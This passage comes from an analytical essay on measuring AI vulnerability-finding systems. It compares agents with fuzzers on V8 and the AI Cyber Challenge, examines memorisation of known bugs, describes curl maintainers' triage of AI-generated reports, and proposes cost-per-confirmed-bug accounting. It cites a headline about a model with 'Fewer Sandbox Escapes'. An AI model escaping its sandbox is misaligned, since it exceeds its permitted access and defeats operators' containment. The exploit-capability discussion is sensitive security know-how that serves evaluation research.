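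Some of the planted bugs were also artificial, like LAVA's. At least three were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and a system could fix them just by deleting the marked code.

The ranking of the teams is weaker evidence than the list of bugs, because each system ran only once. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits, in second place, scored 219.4, but Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. The network tool Wireshark had 47 fuzz targets of about 21 GB each, which needed roughly a terabyte of disk space. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped making much progress around the time they received Wireshark, most likely because they ran out of disk space. A second run with larger disks might have produced a different ranking.

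Automatic checks also accept some bad patches. In a separate experiment on the planted bugs, two AI patching tools produced 110 patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Experts who read them rejected 46, often because the patch hid the symptom or blocked only one way of reaching the bug.

The systems also found real bugs. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Because nobody had planted these bugs, they are the best evidence that the systems would be useful outside the contest. But like OSS-Fuzz's own record, they can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

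### Grading the worst crash

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. The test has no planted bugs and no list of old ones. Anthropic graded the worst crash a model achieved on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a complete *control flow hijack* (tier 5), in which the attacker decides what code the program executes next.

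Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once, and neither went higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and full hijacks of ten fully patched programs.

The scale addresses an old weakness of bug counts, which score a harmless crash the same as a dangerous one. On tiers 1 and 2 alone, Mythos Preview looks a few times better than the earlier models. Its ten hijacks are a difference in kind, and are unlikely to be luck. If two models were equally likely to achieve each of ten independent hijacks, the same model would achieve all ten only once in 512 comparisons. The single crashes at tier 3 are too few to show any difference between Sonnet and Opus.

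The test runs each model only once per entry point, so it can't measure how often a model would succeed if it tried the same program again. As in CyberGym, this hardly affects the overall comparison, because there are thousands of entry points.

The 595 crashes may represent fewer bugs, because the projects have about seven entry points each and a mistake in shared code can cause a crash through several of them. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 1,748 entry points without descriptions, it triggered 56 crashes, which they reduced by hand to 22 previously unknown bugs. That is about 2.5 crashes per bug, far fewer than AFL's hundreds on cxxfilt, but enough to distort a comparison between similar scores.

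An AddressSanitizer report is good evidence of a memory error. Carlini and colleagues say that the tool perfectly separates real bugs from a model's hallucinations, and all 112 bugs that they found with an earlier model and reported to Firefox were genuine. But the mistake can be in the fuzz target instead of the library, so someone still has to check that an ordinary program could trigger the crash. Sheng and colleagues found dozens of faulty targets in OSS-Fuzz.

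Anthropic has since said that its November model is better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Anyone comparing such models now needs to check which configuration the evaluator used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block some cybersecurity tasks, so a low score for Fable could reflect the safeguards more than a lack of ability.

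### Bugs the model may have read about

LAVA's developers warned that public bugs soon become poor tests because people tune their tools to them. Language models make this problem far worse, because a model trained on a large part of the internet may have read the bug report, the fix and the discussion, even if nobody tuned it to those bugs. OSS-Fuzz publishes its reports with the triggering inputs attached, and ARVO packages those inputs with the programs they crash. Mei and colleagues suggest using ARVO's bugs and patches as training data, but ARVO is also the source of most of CyberGym's tasks.

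Memorizing a bug's fix can help a model even if it hasn't memorized the exact input that triggers the bug, because the fix reveals the faulty function and the missing check. GPT-4.1's success rate rose substantially when Wang and colleagues gave it the fix and the location of the crash.

They looked for signs of memorisation by comparing bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff:

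| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer bugs, which is fairly reassuring about those three. GPT-4.1's result is less reassuring because its success rate fell by over 40%. With only 142 newer bugs, the test would miss a true halving of the success rate about half the time. Even a clear drop would be ambiguous, because years of fuzzing may have already removed the easy bugs, leaving newer ones that are harder.

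Wang and colleagues also argued that low scores made memorisation unlikely, but that argument doesn't apply to a model that scores 83%. The before-and-after comparison can't be repeated on a model whose training data runs past April 2025, the date of CyberGym's newest bugs. Carlini and colleagues also say that tests on known bugs make it hard to tell a new ability from a remembered answer, and that Mythos Preview mostly saturates their existing benchmarks.

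Laboratories have turned to bugs that nobody had reported, because a model can't have memorised them. But laboratories that search different programs have no common set of bugs on which to compare their models. DARPA's organisers also planted new bugs to rule out memorisation, though those bugs are now becoming public.

Evaluators could instead keep adding OSS-Fuzz bugs disclosed after each model's training cutoff, since ARVO can collect them automatically, but the supply is limited. CyberGym's 139 more recent bugs came from nearly nine months of disclosures, and on a set that small, a score of 80% would be uncertain by about seven points either way. Evaluators would also need a new set whenever developers trained a model on newer data, because that data could include the old bugs.

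## Do fuzzers and AI agents find the same bugs?

Fuzzers and AI agents find some of the same bugs, but each also finds many that the other misses. The most direct evidence concerns V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google searches V8 for bugs with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and with BigSleep, a system built on a language model. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), written for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, compared the bugs that the two reported from April to September 2026.

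Fuzzilli and BigSleep both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test case for each suspected bug. Both submit their crashes to ClusterFuzz, which files the reports.

### Three ways to count

The winner depends on which reports count:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
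| --- | --- | --- |
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep leads in the first row partly because it found many faults in V8's configuration. For example, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't yet work properly. These faults were real but had little effect on security. Counting only vulnerabilities removes most of them and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

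The second row still contains duplicates, some of them hard to spot. On 11 May ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli crash as a new bug and assigned it to an engineer. It closed the report later that day because the test case no longer caused a failure, although no developer had worked on the report. Groß thinks the crash most likely came from an already reported bug. The two crashes had slightly different stack signatures, so ClusterFuzz didn't match them, and one fix stopped both. Fuzzilli therefore got credit for two vulnerabilities instead of one. Excluding reports marked as duplicates wouldn't correct this, because nobody had marked the second one.

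For the third row, Groß required at least one code change that cited the report. About one in five of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports met this requirement, compared with nearly half of BigSleep's. Fuzzilli's share is probably lower because a fuzzer can trigger the same bug many times in different ways, while BigSleep writes test cases for particular bugs. Some of the excluded reports may have been waiting for a fix.

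Groß calls the final result roughly a tie. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either system, a gap of eight or more would occur by chance over 40% of the time.

### Is the overlap 25% or 60%?

Groß gives two estimates of the overlap between the bugs found by fuzzers and by AI agents. In the bug tracker, 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. In experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which tested what each approach could have found, the overlap was roughly 60%.

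Groß says the tracker method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug that Fuzzilli reports before BigSleep would have found it. Undetected duplicates also lower the measured overlap, because a bug that both systems found can be counted as two.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its system runs an ordinary fuzzer in the background while a language model picks out suspicious code and writes inputs to attack it. The system found 36 of 40 C and C++ bugs from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The background fuzzer was first to find 21 of them and the model-guided part was first to find the other 15, so a record of first finds would show no overlap. But the system still found 35 bugs with the background fuzzer switched off, and 19 with the model-guided part switched off. There were therefore at least 14 bugs that either part could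 find without the other.

Chance lowers the overlap too. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) tested AFuzz, an agent that reads old V8 bug reports and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. The researchers reran AFuzz five times on each of the old reports that had led it to 21 bugs. The best configuration found 15 of the 21 bugs again at least once, but succeeded in only 32 of the 105 attempts, or 30%. Two runs of the same agent can evidently find quite different bugs, so a 25% overlap doesn't prove that Fuzzilli and BigSleep have different abilities.

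The 60% estimate avoids the problem of early fixes, but it could be too high if the language model's training data covered some of the older bugs. Even at 60%, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one approach, and Groß recommends using both.

### What kinds of bug does each miss?

Fuzzers have most trouble with bugs that cause no visible failure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the crashes and sanitizer reports that automated tools rely on, but a language model can compare what the code does with what the code seems meant to do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux*, reports that this work found previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux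 and the Rust compiler. AFuzz found a simple example in V8, which rounded some numbers wrongly on two types of processor, so affected programs kept running with wrong numbers.

Other bugs do cause a failure, but only on an input that a fuzzer is very unlikely to produce. FuzzingBrain V2 found one such planted bug in code that handles timestamps. The code had a table with 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59, and read past the end when the seconds field was 60, as happens in a leap second. An earlier check rejected all such timestamps except certain real leap seconds from the past. The agent noticed that its inputs weren't reaching the faulty function, so it tried historical leap seconds until one worked.

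Agents have the opposite weakness. They can understand a bug and still get the bytes slightly wrong. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a flaw in the Java program ZooKeeper that let a malicious archive write files outside its own folder. The agent produced archives that were nearly right but didn't work, and the fuzzer Jazzer then mutated them until one worked.

### Does the result hold for other programs?

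The V8 comparison covers a single, unusual program. Fuzzilli is built specifically for JavaScript engines, so a general-purpose fuzzer might compare much less well with an agent. Google's fuzzing of V8 is also well established, while BigSleep's automatic searches began only in April 2026. Groß doesn't compare costs because nobody has tuned either system to find bugs cheaply, although ClusterFuzz, unlike BigSleep, has had some work on its efficiency.

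Three other tests give very different ratios:

| Code tested | Fuzzer alone | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects | Jazzer: 8 | Gondar: 41 |
| 40 C and C++ bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge | Ordinary fuzzers, three runs combined: 30 | FuzzingBrain V2: 36 |
| Current V8 | Fuzzilli, 72 hours: 0 | AFuzz, about a month: 40, including 3 duplicates |

Gondar and FuzzingBrain V2 both contain a fuzzer, so the first two rows measure what agents add to fuzzing.

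Team Atlanta ran Jazzer on the Java projects with 3 cores for 12 hours per target, and it exploited eight vulnerabilities. It exploited eight again with 50 cores for 24 hours, which was 33 times as much computing and cost $3,264. It never reached 46% of the vulnerabilities, and it reached another 39% without triggering them. Gondar adds language-model agents to Jazzer, and seven of its finds needed both the agents and the fuzzer. The comparison may overstate Gondar's advantage, because Team Atlanta built both Gondar and the benchmark, planted 15 of the bugs itself, and took 20 more from the contest it had won with Gondar's help.

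The gap on the C and C++ bugs is much smaller. The result for ordinary fuzzers comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues' analysis of the contest. FuzzingBrain V2's developers helped it by specifying which fuzz target and sanitizer would expose each bug.

Fuzzilli's failure to find any bugs in V8 is weak evidence about what the fuzzer can do, since Google's own copies of Fuzzilli led to 37 fixed vulnerabilities there in six months. Google fuzzes V8 constantly, so a 72-hour run mostly repeats searches that have already failed. Fuzzilli's result does suggest that the bugs AFuzz found were not easy for a fuzzer to find, although V8's own fuzzers had found one of the three duplicates a day before AFuzz's developers reported it. V8's developers had fixed 28 of AFuzz's finds by the time of the paper.

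AI agents have found many bugs in projects that were already heavily fuzzed. BigSleep's first bug in real software, in 2024, was a buffer overflow in SQLite. SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers couldn't find it with traditional fuzzing, though they ran the fuzzer for only 150 CPU-hours, which is tiny by OSS-Fuzz's standards. FuzzingBrain V2 found 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects, normally with a budget of $200 per project. Maintainers have confirmed 26 of them and fixed 23.

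### Forty-five reports, five vulnerabilities

A maintainer has to decide whether each of these reports is right. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer software curl, has published unusually detailed records of this work. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in May, Stenberg said that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. curl's maintainers stopped accepting security reports for all of July to recover.

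Stenberg (2026) says that reports of invented bugs have practically disappeared since spring 2026. In his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he describes the newer reports as polished and technically correct but often wrong about security, in that the flaw is real but an attacker couldn't use it. Many are also duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. Assessing one report takes hours to days, and the better ones take longer. Once the maintainers have confirmed a bug, fixing it is usually quick.

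In November, curl received a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's models search open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change proposed in the wrong report would have introduced the flaw the report described. Eleven of the real problems were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. The batch could therefore count as 45 reports, 41 real problems, 30 fixed problems or five vulnerabilities.

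In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake, who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2 almost alone, describes receiving 372 reports from the same service and finding no false positives. The project had already been through years of fuzzing and code analysis. The difference from curl's experience may be smaller than it sounds, because a false positive here seems to mean a report of a fault that doesn't exist, and by that standard 91% of curl's batch was correct too. The maintainers of curl have also deliberately raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and a low confirmation rate can reflect a strict maintainer as well as a poor tool.

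The maintainers can't ignore these reports. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 22 flaws in one release. One of them was only the third flaw since 2021 that the project had rated high severity. By then AI had played some part in every security report curl received.

### What does a confirmed bug cost?

A count of reports rewards a tool for filing duplicates, harmless faults and mistakes, all of which make work for someone else. A better measure would be

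cost per bug = (computing cost + cost of checking every report) / distinct bugs confirmed and fixed

Published costs per bug usually cover only computing. Team Atlanta spent $11.21 per exploited vulnerability when Gondar used the open-weight model GLM-5, and $66 to $74 with leading commercial models. FuzzingBrain V2's figures imply about $50 per bug, with more than half of the money spent on the four bugs it never found. AFuzz cost between $124 and $331 per bug at its highest reasoning setting with a budget of about $1,000, depending on how its developers divided the work between agents. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) mentions a search by OpenAI that found 948 bugs in Linux for about $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 each. The targets differ too much to rank the systems by these figures.

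Checking findings can cost far more than searching for bugs. Stenberg's talk quotes Contrast Security's example of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000 in total, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products, and the half hour is an assumption, but half an hour per finding would be optimistic for curl.

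Including this work can reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each find ten real bugs, and checking a report takes two hours at $70 an hour:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports filed | 100 | 20 |
| Computing cost | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Checking cost | $14,000 | $2,800 |
| Computing cost per confirmed bug | $100 | $200 |
| Total cost per confirmed bug | $1,500 | $480 |

Agent A looks half as expensive to the company that runs it, but it costs about three times as much when maintainers' time is included.

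This measure still treats all bugs as equally serious. A tool that found only curl's high-severity flaw would score worse than one that found five trivial ones. The result also depends on the maintainers, who may take months to confirm a good report if they are overworked.

The average cost per bug can understate the cost of finding harder bugs. Gondar found 35 vulnerabilities with GLM-5 for $392 in total, and 41 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model, for at least $2,700 ($66 or more per bug). The six additional vulnerabilities therefore cost nearly $400 each.

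A team that already runs a fuzzer should divide an agent's cost by the number of bugs the agent finds that the fuzzer would have missed. The uncertainty about overlap matters most in this calculation. If Groß's percentages are shares of all the distinct vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli would have missed about 29 of BigSleep's 45 at 25% overlap, but only about 14 at 60%. BigSleep's total bill would be the same in both cases, so each additional vulnerability would cost about twice as much at 60% overlap.
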